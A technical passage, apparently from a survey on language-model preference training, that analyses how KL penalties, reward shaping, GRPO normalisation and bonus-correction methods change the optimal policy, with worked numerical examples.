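The KL-regularised target multiplies these preferences by the reference policy, which biases it towards the responses that policy favours. With β = 1, the odds between two responses are the reference odds times the preference odds. The bias hurts minorities when the reference policy already favours the majority's response. If people prefer a response 60 to 40 and the reference policy favours it 99 to 1, the target chooses it 99.3% of the time. If the reference policy instead favours the other response 99 to 1, the target chooses the majority's response only 1.5% of the time. In the running example, preference matching gives (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), so the KL target over-represents A, the least popular response.

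Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*, and apply the term to KL-regularised training with a very lopsided reference policy. Raheja and Pochhi use it for training without a KL penalty, where the policy always gives the top-scoring response, a result that Xiao and colleagues also prove.

To find an objective whose optimum is preference matching, Xiao and colleagues add to the reward an unknown function R of the response's own probability. For one prompt with k responses, the objective is Σ πᵢ(rᵢ + R(πᵢ)), with probabilities that sum to one. At the maximum, the derivative must be the same for every response:

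rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) = constant.

Preference matching means that rᵢ = log πᵢ + constant. Substituting this gives R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant. The left side is the derivative of πR(π), so integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

C₁ depends only on the prompt. The average of C₂/π is kC₂, which is the same for every policy that gives all k responses some probability. The remaining term, −log π, is an entropy term with a weight of 1. The new objective therefore equals the standard one at β = 1 plus a bonus of −log πref(y|x), which removes the reference policy from the target. By the condition above, this bonus leaves the target unchanged only if the reference policy is uniform.

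C₂ can also differ between responses, because the average of C₂(x, y)/π(y|x) under π is still a sum that does not depend on π. The condition covers only bonuses that do not depend on the policy, so this term does not contradict it. The same cancellation occurs in the objective of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which divides each outcome's reward by its probability and adds a KL penalty. The paper describes the result as a compromise between choosing outcomes in proportion to their rewards and staying near the reference policy. But in the objective as printed, the reward part is constant, so with positive rewards the optimum is the reference policy. Training produces the intended compromise only if it treats the probability in the denominator as fixed when computing the gradient.

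Other methods of training on preferences may be unable to match them. One such method is game-theoretic alignment, which trains a policy to win comparisons against a rival policy. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches those preferences, even when they follow the Bradley-Terry model.

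### Preference matching in practice

Removing the reference policy also removes what kept the model writing sensible text. Every possible string now has a weight of exp(r), and meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones. Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta, this way. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF.

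They therefore use the entropy term only where the reference probability is above a threshold, and the KL penalty elsewhere. They prove that this matches preferences among the responses above the threshold. But their thresholds range from 0.1 to 0.5, and a 100-token response with a perplexity of 5 has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so the rule would make almost no difference if applied to whole responses. The large differences in their results suggest that they applied it to each token during training. In that case, the target gains a factor of πref for every token below the threshold, and the theorem no longer guarantees a match.

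Setting the threshold to 0.3 and β to 1 lowered the average divergence between Llama 2 7B's pairwise preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. Average length rose from 108 tokens to 254, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The policy matched the reward model better, but its output became less diverse, whereas an entropy term should increase diversity at the exact optimum.

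Slocum and colleagues attribute the problem to β. When the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the target policy raises their preference odds to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, an 80–20 preference becomes a 99.9999% to 0.0001% split. Such a policy still satisfies the guarantee against mode collapse in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which requires only that every action have nonzero probability.

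Their remedy gives entropy and closeness to the reference policy separate weights. If the entropy weight is α, the target is proportional to πref^(β/α) · exp(r/α), the same family that an entropy bonus of weight α − β produces. Setting α to 1 restores the original preference odds, apart from a weak influence from the reference policy. For example, suppose β = 0.1, one response is preferred 60–40, and the reference policy favours it 99 to 1. The target then gives that response a probability of about 70%, compared with 99.98% under the standard objective.

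*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of diversity to maximising average reward, and finds that the KL penalty opposes it. This is a better account than that of Slocum and colleagues, who blame the KL penalty, because weakening the penalty makes the loss worse. Developers cannot simply raise the penalty's weight, β, because that keeps the model close to a less well-aligned reference policy, as *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. When many responses share the top reward, the exact target policy keeps them in their reference proportions, so a small β does not make it collapse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that collapse in that setting happens because models cannot represent the target and settle on a few valid responses instead.

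### Should a model match preferences?

The result of preference matching depends on how one counts responses. Suppose C has two equally good wordings, each with half of C's reference probability. Under the KL target, the two wordings still have a combined probability of 0.529. Under preference matching, each gets the full weight of exp(2), so their combined probability rises from 0.665 to 0.799 although nobody's preferences have changed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness in reward learning, where adding near-copies of a response to the comparison data can change the learned rewards. Language models can produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so a policy that matches preferences between individual strings need not reflect the share of people who hold each view.

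Annotators also disagree partly because they make mistakes. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where annotators disagree 37% of the time. An entropy weight between the standard value and the value for proportional representation gave the best results. They suggest that giving extra weight to the majority can filter out random mistakes, much as a vote does.

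Matching the proportions of human preferences, even accurately, is sometimes the wrong goal. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of people believe a misconception, a model should not repeat it in half of its answers. Xiao and colleagues accept this and ask for matching proportions only on prompts with no single correct answer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses a different standard, the highest average utility achievable within a fixed KL distance of the reference policy. By that standard, giving people the less preferred response 40% of the time lowers average utility, even if 40% of them would have chosen it.

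## Token-level shaping in reinforcement learning from human feedback

The reward usually arrives only at the end of a response, so the training algorithm has to determine which of several hundred tokens contributed to it. Developers can make this easier by adding smaller rewards along the way, and the optimal policy doesn't change if these add up to the same total for every response to a given prompt. Potential-based shaping is a way to design such rewards.

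The problem this method solves is older than language models. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on it describe a simulated bicycle that loses a point per step and earns 100 at a goal. If each step in the right direction also earns 3 points, the bicycle can earn more by riding in circles than by reaching the goal, because it collects the bonus on every lap and gets no extra penalty for steps in the wrong direction. Randløv and Alstrøm reported such an agent in 1998, which rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

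Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, charge for the way back. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action and γ the discount factor. Their theorem has a sufficiency half and a necessity half. Sufficiency means that a shaping reward of this form never changes the set of optimal policies, whatever the potential. To prove it for a sequence of states s₀, …, s_N, add up the discounted shaping rewards:

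Σ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), with t running from 0 to N − 1.

Each intermediate potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so it cancels. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which doesn't depend on the policy. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too, and trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975.

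The necessity half means that for any shaping reward of another form, there is some combination of transition probabilities and original rewards in which the added reward makes a suboptimal policy look optimal. The abstract includes the condition "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (the Markov decision process, the formal description of the task). The result therefore restricts designers who want a guarantee without knowing the task, but a bonus of another form may do no harm in a particular task. For a known task, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, prove a looser condition: at every point, the actions best under the intermediate rewards must be among those best for the final outcome.

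### The discount and the end of the response

The shaping formula has to use the same discount as the objective. Suppose a developer copies shaping code with γ = 0.99 into an undiscounted RLHF run, with a potential of 1 for every partial response and 0 at the end. Each token except the last then receives a shaping reward of −0.01, so the shaping acts as a length penalty and changes the target policy exactly as the explicit penalty of 0.01 per token did earlier.

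The potential of the final state matters because the policy influences which final state it reaches. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) says that Ng and colleagues left the potential of goal states open. They ruled out shaping rewards after the goal, but the step into the goal already uses the goal's potential. Grześ gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. For any γ above 10/99, shaping makes the zero-reward state look better.

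Dropping the shaping reward on the last step does not solve this, because the potential of the state before that step then remains in the sum. Grześ solves it by setting the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops, which for a language model includes responses cut off at the length limit. Any constant would also work if γ = 1, but with a smaller γ only zero works in general, because the constant is multiplied by γᴺ, which varies with the response length N.

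For text, the telescoping sum also shows that shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged, because −Φ(x) depends only on the prompt. Gleave and Toyer prove the general version (Theorem 4.2) for tasks in which the next state can be random. Shaping lowers the soft value of every action in state s by Φ(s). The soft-optimal policy chooses actions in proportion to the exponential of these values, so the common factor cancels. Their proof concerns sequences that need not end, so anyone applying it to text has to add the terminal condition.

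### Every token reward is a difference of potentials

In a maze, two routes can lead to the same square, and arbitrary bonuses may add up to more along one route than along the other. No single potential for that square can then match both totals. In text generation, only one route leads to each partial response, because the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far.

For any token reward b(s, a), let Φ(s) be the sum of b over the tokens leading to s. Adding token a to s gives s′ and changes this sum by b(s, a), so Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = b(s, a). With γ = 1, every token reward therefore has the form the theorem requires. This includes a length penalty of 0.01 per token, whose potential is −0.01 times the number of tokens so far. The penalty still changes the optimal policy because its final potential differs between responses, at −1 for 100 tokens, −1.5 for 150 and −3 for 300.

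The fact that a token reward is potential-based is therefore no evidence that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For text, that depends entirely on the potential's value at the end of the response. This is consistent with the converse that Gleave and Toyer derive for deterministic tasks. If two token rewards have the same soft-optimal policy, they differ by shaping whose potential is the difference between their soft value functions, which are both zero once the response is complete.

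A two-token version of the example makes this easy to check by hand. A again opens with "No", and B and C open with "Yes". The potential is deliberately bad, with a value of 3 after "No", 1 after "Yes" and 0 for the prompt.

| Response | Original reward | Shaping on first token | Shaping on second token | Total reward | Total without the second payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
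| B | 1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | +1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

With the terminal condition, the second token's shaping reward cancels the first's, so the target stays at (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) even though the potential is highest for the worst response. If the developer leaves out the final shaping reward, the target becomes about (0.617, 0.136, 0.247).

### The token rewards inside DPO

DPO learns from comparisons of whole responses, yet its implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what the individual terms are. Let V*(s) be the highest average of future reward, minus β times future drift, that a policy can achieve from the partial response s. It is zero once the response is complete. The target policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by exp((r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s))/β), and taking logarithms gives

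β log(π*(a|s)/πref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

So at the target policy, DPO's token rewards are the true token rewards shaped by the optimal value function V*. In the example, V* is 1.027 for the prompt, 1.523 after "Yes" and 0 after "No", so "Yes" gets a reward of 0.496 and "No" gets −1.027. The second token gets −0.523 in B and 0.477 in C. Adding the reward for "Yes" gives the same implicit rewards as before, −0.027 for B and 0.973 for C.

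DPO token rewards would be the same if the true reward arrived with the first token of each response, with the last, or in any other division with the same total for each response. A DPO token reward therefore measures how much a token changes the prospects of the response, and it cannot be used to identify which words the annotators objected to. Rafailov and colleagues examined the token rewards of a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management". Both errors stood out in the token rewards. This result is qualitative and comes from a handful of examples, but it is expected from the formula, since the prospects of a summary drop at the token that makes it wrong.

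Ng and colleagues had already recommended V* as a potential. Shaping with it makes the optimal value zero in every state, so the policy only needs to choose the action with the highest immediate reward. A learned approximation loses this property. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, find that errors matter when the best action in some state has a learned value other than zero, and that the damage depends on how much reward a policy can accumulate by looping. Text has no loops, but responses can get longer, so an error of +0.01 on the best token in every state would reward the policy for writing more.

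Rafailov and colleagues found something similar in an experiment. Because token log-probabilities add up to reward plus future value, searching for a likely response under a DPO model should also find a good one. Keeping five candidate continuations at each step raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 10–15%, but keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse.

### What shaping can still change

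Policy-gradient methods multiply the gradient of each token's log-probability by a weight, typically the total reward from that token onwards. The shaping rewards from state s onwards telescope to −Φ(s), which does not depend on the token chosen in s, so their average effect on the gradient is zero. The −Φ(s) term acts as a baseline and changes only how noisy the gradient estimates are.

Shaping can greatly reduce or increase the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose the policy has just written "Yes" and has the reference probabilities of 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The average gradient on the score for C is 0.24. Without shaping, a single sample estimates it with a variance of 0.61. The variance falls to 0.01 if the potential after "Yes" is 1.4, which is the average reward from that point, and rises to 5.1 if the potential is −3.

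The opening token gains nothing from this potential. Its weight is the final reward minus Φ(x), so the signal at the start of the response is as sparse as ever. Better credit for early tokens requires an algorithm that relies on nearby rewards and lets a learned value estimate, the critic, stand in for distant ones. PPO does this. It builds its weights from terms of the form r + V(s′) − V(s), where V is the critic, and shaping turns each term into

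r + (Φ + V)(s′) − (Φ + V)(s).

With potential-based shaping, a run whose critic starts at V computes the same temporal-difference errors as an unshaped run whose critic starts at Φ + V. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a similar result for algorithms that learn action values. Shaping therefore helps early in training if the potential is a good estimate of future reward, and otherwise skews the updates until the critic corrects the error.

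### Dense rewards from the reward model's attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reward each token of a response by dividing the reward model's final score among the tokens in proportion to their attention weights in the model's last layer. They claim that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping and so leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

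Chan and colleagues' proof covers a version that adds the token shares to the original final reward. The potential is the final score times the cumulative share of attention. Since the shares sum to one, the potential ends at the final score instead of zero, and the total reward doubles. Doubling the reward preserves the hard optimum but changes the soft optimum. In practice, they avoid this with a second formula that reduces the final reward by the amount the tokens receive, which keeps the total constant in their experiments.

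Even when the total is kept constant, the shares depend on the finished response, so "Yes" earns one amount if C follows and another if B does. The shares therefore cannot come from a potential, which must assign a single number to each partial response. This matters in PPO, which weights each token by the rewards from that token onwards. Ignoring earlier rewards is normally safe because a token cannot affect them, but here the second token determines how much the first one earned.

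Suppose attention splits the whole reward evenly between the two tokens. Choosing C over B then gains only 0.5 at the second token, although C is better by a full point. The other half goes to "Yes", where it can't affect the choice between B and C. With β = 1 and an accurate critic, training would settle at about (0.184, 0.389, 0.428), where C is less likely than in the target policy.

The experiments mostly measure how fast the reward rises. The table gives the average reward during training, including for a baseline that spreads the score evenly over the tokens.

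| Task and model | Attention shares | Final reward only | Even shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
| Summaries, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7 billion parameters) | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

On film reviews, the attention method matched ordinary RLHF's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. The difference on summaries is within the margin of error. On dialogue, spreading the reward evenly did nearly as well as using attention, so most of the gain came from spreading it at all. An automatic judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model's answers 69% of the time. Chan and colleagues reason that the optimal policies are the same and that smoother optimisation found a better local optimum. Smoother optimisation may well explain the gain, but the runs may also have had different optimal policies.

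### Dividing by the spread of a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the standard objective, in which the KL penalty is a separate term with a fixed weight.

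Subtracting the mean changes the optimal policy only slightly. Because the mean includes each response's own reward, subtracting it shrinks the average gradient a little, but by the same factor for every prompt, which amounts to a small overall change in β. Dividing by the standard deviation σ in effect gives each prompt its own β, because reward r/σ with penalty weight β has the same optimal policy as reward r with weight βσ. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), which compares GRPO with two of its variants, also identifies this division as the step that changes the objective.

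A second prompt might have the same reference probabilities as the example but rewards of (0, 0.1, 0.2). Its responses hardly differ in quality, so the right target, about (0.465, 0.308, 0.227), is close to the reference policy. Dividing by σ makes the second prompt's rewards identical to those of the first, so GRPO pushes the policy equally hard on both prompts.

The effective β also changes during training, because σ depends on the current policy. As the policy concentrates on C, σ shrinks and each reward gap has a larger effect on the update. With β = 1, very large groups and an exact KL gradient, a run that starts at the reference policy settles at about (0.056, 0.194, 0.750). With β = 0.5, it converges to always answering C, although the KL-regularised target still gives the other two responses a fifth of the probability. Small groups limit the effect, since a group whose rewards are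 all equal produces no update.

For rewards that are simply right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the policy is right. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that dividing the gradient of p by this standard deviation gives the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), which becomes the new objective. It still rises with p, so the hard optimum is unchanged, but improvements on very hard and very easy prompts count for more. Going from 1% to 2% raises the new objective about four times as much as going from 50% to 51%.

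The paper also examines runs that subtract the KL penalty from the reward before normalising. It argues against this because the division then distorts the penalty by a factor of 1/√(p(1 − p)). That objection holds if the aim is the arcsine objective with an undistorted penalty. If the aim is the original objective J, subtracting the penalty first is the right choice, because the division rescales reward and penalty together and the gradient for each prompt is still zero at π*. Every response has the same penalised reward at π*, so any group sampled there gives an advantage of zero. However, normalised updates don't shrink as the policy approaches π*, so training needs a decreasing step size to converge.

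Experiments show that the division can change where training settles, though short runs may not reveal this. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates where training with a diversity bonus should settle. With groups of four, the division moves the predicted probability from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained nine-billion-parameter model reached 0.695. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. Removing both the division and GRPO's length normalisation gave accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for the standard method. Every variant was still changing after 80 steps, so the comparison is weak evidence of where they would settle.

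Developers who want to normalise without giving each prompt its own β can divide by the same number for every prompt. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) does this with a running average of the spread, and finds no difference from GRPO's scaling larger than the variation between random seeds.

### Shaping combined with GRPO

If a shaping reward satisfies the terminal condition and the developer sums each response's rewards before normalising, GRPO's advantages are the same with and without it. If the developer normalises each step separately, the shaping terms no longer cancel. For example, with the bad potential from the two-token example and a large group sampled from the reference policy, the first-step rewards of 3 for A and 1 for B and C become +1 and −1. The second-step rewards of −3 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C become −0.98, 0.75 and 1.33. The totals are then 0.02, −0.25 and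 0.33, so A now ranks above B.

In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine shaping with GRPO to train a model that answers questions about images and can run code to crop or enlarge them. To judge whether running the code helped, they make the model give a short answer before the code runs and another after it has reasoned about the result. Each answer scores +1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if unreadable. The bonus is the second score minus the first.

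Feng and colleagues treat the score as a potential and cite the theorem, with the terminal condition, to justify the bonus. They call this "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee" because they normalise the bonus over the group and because the short answers only approximate the value of a state. The second reason does not weaken the guarantee, since any potential preserves the optimal policy, however poorly it approximates the value.

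A more serious problem is that the bonus covers only the middle of the telescoping sum. It omits the step from the prompt to the first short answer and the final step back to zero. As a result, two responses that both end with the right answer can earn different rewards. A response that was right all along earns no bonus, while one that was wrong before the code ran earns 2. At the weight of 0.15 that Feng and colleagues use, and before normalisation, their total rewards are 1 and 1.3. The bonus therefore favours a policy that reasons badly first and lets the code correct it. The method also switches the bonus off when the code makes the answer worse, which removes negative terms that a telescoping sum would need.

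The trained seven-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, against 63.7% for the next best agent of its kind. The bonus may have helped by directing credit to useful code, but the theorem does not guarantee that the model was still training towards the original optimum.

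## Methods that convert an arbitrary bonus into a harmless one

Few useful bonuses satisfy the terminal condition of potential-based shaping, and novelty bonuses are a typical example of those that don't. A simple version adds α/n to the reward on the nth visit to a state. Another, Random Network Distillation (RND), trains a network to predict the outputs of a fixed random network and gives a larger bonus where the predictions are poor, which is usually where the agent has seldom been. Both bonuses depend on the agent's history as well as its current state, and both can give the agent more reward for continuing to explore than for finishing the task.

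A bonus rewritten as a difference of potentials can still change the optimal policy. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) trains a language model with a reward of 0 for a wrong answer and, for a correct one, 1 − α plus α times a score for the quality of the reasoning. It derives the score from differences of potentials between sentences and claims that the optimal policy stays the same. But over a whole response the differences add up to the final score, and nothing cancels it. All correct answers would tie without the bonus, so making only the best-reasoned ones optimal changes the optimal policy, though the change may well be an improvement.

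### Paying the bonus back

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, pay the bonus as usual until the last step of an episode, and then charge the agent for all of it. If Fₙ is the bonus at step n and the episode has N steps, the bonus on the last step becomes

F′ = −Σ γ^(n+1−N) · Fₙ, with n running from 0 to N − 2.

The negative powers of γ offset the discount on the later penalty. With γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on the first two steps, the penalty on the third step is 1.79. Multiplying it by the discount factor of 0.81 gives 1.45, which equals the discounted value of the two bonuses. The discounted bonuses and penalty therefore sum to zero in every episode, whatever the agent does.

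Forbes and colleagues prove that this conversion preserves the set of hard-optimal policies if no bonus depends on later actions. At any step, the remaining bonuses and deductions then sum to the negative of what the agent has already received, which its next action can't change. The attention shares of Chan and colleagues don't meet this condition.

Novelty bonuses are always positive, so subtracting their accumulated total at the final step makes the end of every episode look bad early in training. A centred version avoids this by subtracting the bonus's running average at each step before the last. A more general method, Generalized Reward Matching, lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus, for example ten steps after adding it. Forbes and colleagues prove that this method covers every potential-based bonus that preserves the optimal policy.

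These methods were tested in DoorKey, a small maze where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The only task reward is 1 at the goal, and the bonus for the nth visit to a square is α/n. With α = 0.025 and a discount factor γ of 0.995, waiting one step just before the goal lowers the discounted task reward by 0.005, while a second visit to the same square earns a bonus of 0.0125, so the ordinary bonus rewards delay. The table gives the average episode length at the end of training and, in brackets, the number of training steps needed to converge.

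| Repayment of the bonus | Centred | Not centred |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the episode | 51.2 (1.26 million) | 634.7 (never) |
| After 10 steps | 38.0 (1.19 million) | 37.6 (1.18 million) |
| After 1 step | 37.5 (1.67 million) | 35.7 (5.86 million) |
| None (ordinary bonus) | not tested | 62.0 (6.07 million) |

Without any bonus, the agent almost never reached the goal. The theorem covers all six versions with repayment, but one of them failed completely and another settled on routes about 40% longer than the best one.

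A bonus that adds up to zero can speed up learning because the critic takes time to learn that the bonus is later subtracted. Forbes and colleagues describe the late subtraction as an advantage for this reason. The benefit disappears in algorithms such as GRPO that use full returns instead of a critic's estimates.

Partly for this reason, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, do not try to guarantee invariance by construction. Their method learns how to combine the bonus with the task reward, scoring each combination by how well the resulting policy does on the task reward alone. It can reduce the weight of a harmful bonus to zero, but this requires a second optimisation around the one that trains the policy.

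### Fading the bonus out

Advice from a person or another program raises the same problem as novelty. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a conversion called dynamic potential-based advice. It trains a second value function, Φ(s, a), on the negative of the advice, so that the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) gradually comes to equal the advice. They claimed that the optimal policy stays the same if Φ starts at zero.

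In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found the error. The telescoping sum leaves −Φ(s, a) at its current value, not its starting value. Since this Φ depends on the action as well as the state, the remainder can change which action looks best.

They confirmed this in a grid of four squares, with advice that gave a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the agent did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration. Adding the current Φ back when choosing actions restored the optimal policy. But with good advice, an agent using the corrected method learned more slowly than one with no advice. Good advice makes Φ more and more negative, so the correction subtracts more from an advised action than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

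Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES) does not change the task reward. The agent learns one value function from the task reward and another from the advice. It chooses actions using the first plus ξ times the second, and ξ falls in equal steps from 1 to 0. Once ξ reaches 0, the agent chooses actions using only the value function learned from the task reward.

Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES on a 20-by-20 grid, with advice to move right or down, and on balancing a pole on a cart, with advice to push in the direction of the lean. PIES learned faster than both an unadvised agent and the corrected older method. In the four-square grid, it also reached the optimum despite bad advice. However, they faded out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, which a developer can't do without knowing whether the advice is good.

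Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates methods that preserve the optimum throughout training from those, like PIES, that recover it only in the limit. He also points out that fading a potential-based term can break its guarantee. If the weight w changes during an episode, the shaping reward has to be γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w′ is the next weight. Multiplying γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) by w instead leaves terms that don't cancel. For a language model, changing w only between responses avoids the problem.

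### Correcting the bonus only where it changes the best action

Repayment removes everything a bonus adds to the return, including parts that would never have changed the best action. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, try to keep those parts. Their method, ADOPS, uses separate critics for the task reward and the bonus. Let A_E be the advantage of an action on the task reward, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average, and let A_I be its advantage on the bonus. Rearranged, their rule changes the bonus so that the combined advantage becomes

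- min(A_E + A_I, −ε) if A_E is negative, where ε is a tiny positive number;
- max(A_E + A_I, 0) otherwise.

An action that is worse than average on the task therefore stays worse than average, however large its bonus. The rule leaves a bonus unchanged if it does not reverse the sign of the action's advantage. Forbes and colleagues prove that the rule preserves the hard optimum, assuming that the critics are accurate and that the algorithm does not settle on a policy if changing one action would give a strictly preferable one.

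The proof covers bonuses that are not potential-based. The paper's simplest example is a bonus equal to the task reward. Adding it doubles the reward, which cannot change the best action, but the bonus is not potential-based because its total depends on what the agent does. Repayment would cancel this bonus. An ideal version of ADOPS, which compares actions using the optimal values instead of the current policy's, leaves it unchanged.

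The main experiment used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards are so rare that agents usually need a novelty bonus to score at all. All methods started from PPO with RND.

- *Repayment at the end* never scored. Episodes can last 4,500 steps, and with a discount of 0.99 for the bonus, the charge for an early bonus grows by a factor of more than 10¹⁹. The agent learned to stand still. Each version had only one run, but the arithmetic explains the failure.
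- *Repayment after one step* scored significantly less than the ordinary bonus, with or without centring (p = 0.009 with centring and 0.031 without, ten runs each).
- *Fading* did well at first, then declined sharply as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered. This version faded the bonus in the reward, not in the choice of actions as PIES originally does.
- *ADOPS* scored more on average than the ordinary bonus. The difference was significant only for a variant that phased the correction in gradually (p = 0.038, 20 runs).

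Preserving the optimal policy does not guarantee good performance in a finite run. Under fading, the agent's objective became the original one halfway through, but its performance on that objective got worse.

### Which conversions survive a KL penalty

The theorems behind these conversions apply only to the optimal policy without regularization, so they don't cover objectives with a KL penalty. For those objectives, the formula for the target policy is enough to determine which conversions still work.

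Subtracting the sum of the earlier bonuses at the last token makes an arbitrary per-token bonus harmless. Every complete response then receives a total bonus of zero, which leaves the target policy unchanged. The usual RLHF discount of 1 also keeps this correction from exploding, since it is just the sum of the earlier bonuses. If centring subtracts an average from every token, the correction has to add it back, or the centring works as a length penalty. As with any shaping reward, the correction also has to cover responses cut off at the length limit. Normalising each step separately would undo it.

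Subtracting the bonus at the last step leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it also means that the bonus can only shift credit between tokens. If a developer gives a bonus only for the complete response, such as a score for its overall quality, the bonus is added at the last step and the subtraction cancels it.

ADOPS as published does not keep the target policy. In the running example, the ideal version would not correct a bonus of 0.9 for B, because C is still the best response, even though that bonus makes B the most likely one. The practical version corrects more, because B's task reward is below the policy's average. With exact critics, β = 1 and a separate KL term, training would settle at about (0.151, 0.403, 0.446). C is the most likely response again, but B's probability is still 11 percentage points too high. The ideal version would also not correct the bonus that doubles the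 reward, which moves the target too.

A developer could include the KL penalty in the task reward that ADOPS compares. At the target policy, every response has the same reward after the penalty. At any other policy that gives every response some probability, at least one response has a below-average penalised reward, and the rule keeps pushing its probability down. With exact critics, training could therefore settle only at the target. But near the target the penalised rewards are almost equal, so small errors in the critics would determine which responses the bonus favours. Forbes and colleagues did not test this version.

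Fading restores the target policy only when the weight of the bonus reaches zero. Until then, the bonus shifts the target like any other bonus on whole responses, and the shift is small only once the weight w is small relative to β. Suppose β is 0.1, two responses differ by 1 in their bonus, and w falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 1,000 updates. With 100 updates to go, the bonus still multiplies their target odds by 2.7, and with 10 to go, by 1.1. The policy lags behind this moving target, so stopping training when the weight reaches zero can leave much of the bonus's effect in place.

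More training may not remove the bonus's effect. If the bonus has lowered a good response's probability to one in a million, the policy will rarely sample it, and a run of ordinary length has little chance of restoring it. The bonus can also affect the learned reward. When developers collect new comparisons during training, they usually take responses from the current policy. A reward model fitted to those comparisons is trained on more of the responses the bonus favoured and may be less accurate on others. The target policy then still depends on the bonus through the learned reward, even though the final objective no longer contains it.

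## Offsets and shaping terms inside the DPO loss

DPO has no separate reward, so a developer who wants to add a bonus has to put it inside the loss. The usual way is to subtract an offset Δ from the difference in implicit rewards:

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) − Δ), where r̂(x, y) = β log(πθ(y|x)/πref(y|x)).

If Δ is a difference b(x, y_w) − b(x, y_l), where b is computed for each response separately, the new optimal policy has a simple formula. Otherwise, there may be no policy that fits every pair.

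### How an offset moves the optimum

Take two responses, y₁ and y₂, whose true rewards differ by g, so that annotators choose y₁ with probability σ(g). Let m be the gap between their implicit rewards, and let δ = b(y₁) − b(y₂). The offset is δ when y₁ wins and −δ when y₂ wins, so the average loss is

−σ(g) · log σ(m − δ) − σ(−g) · log σ(−(m − δ)).

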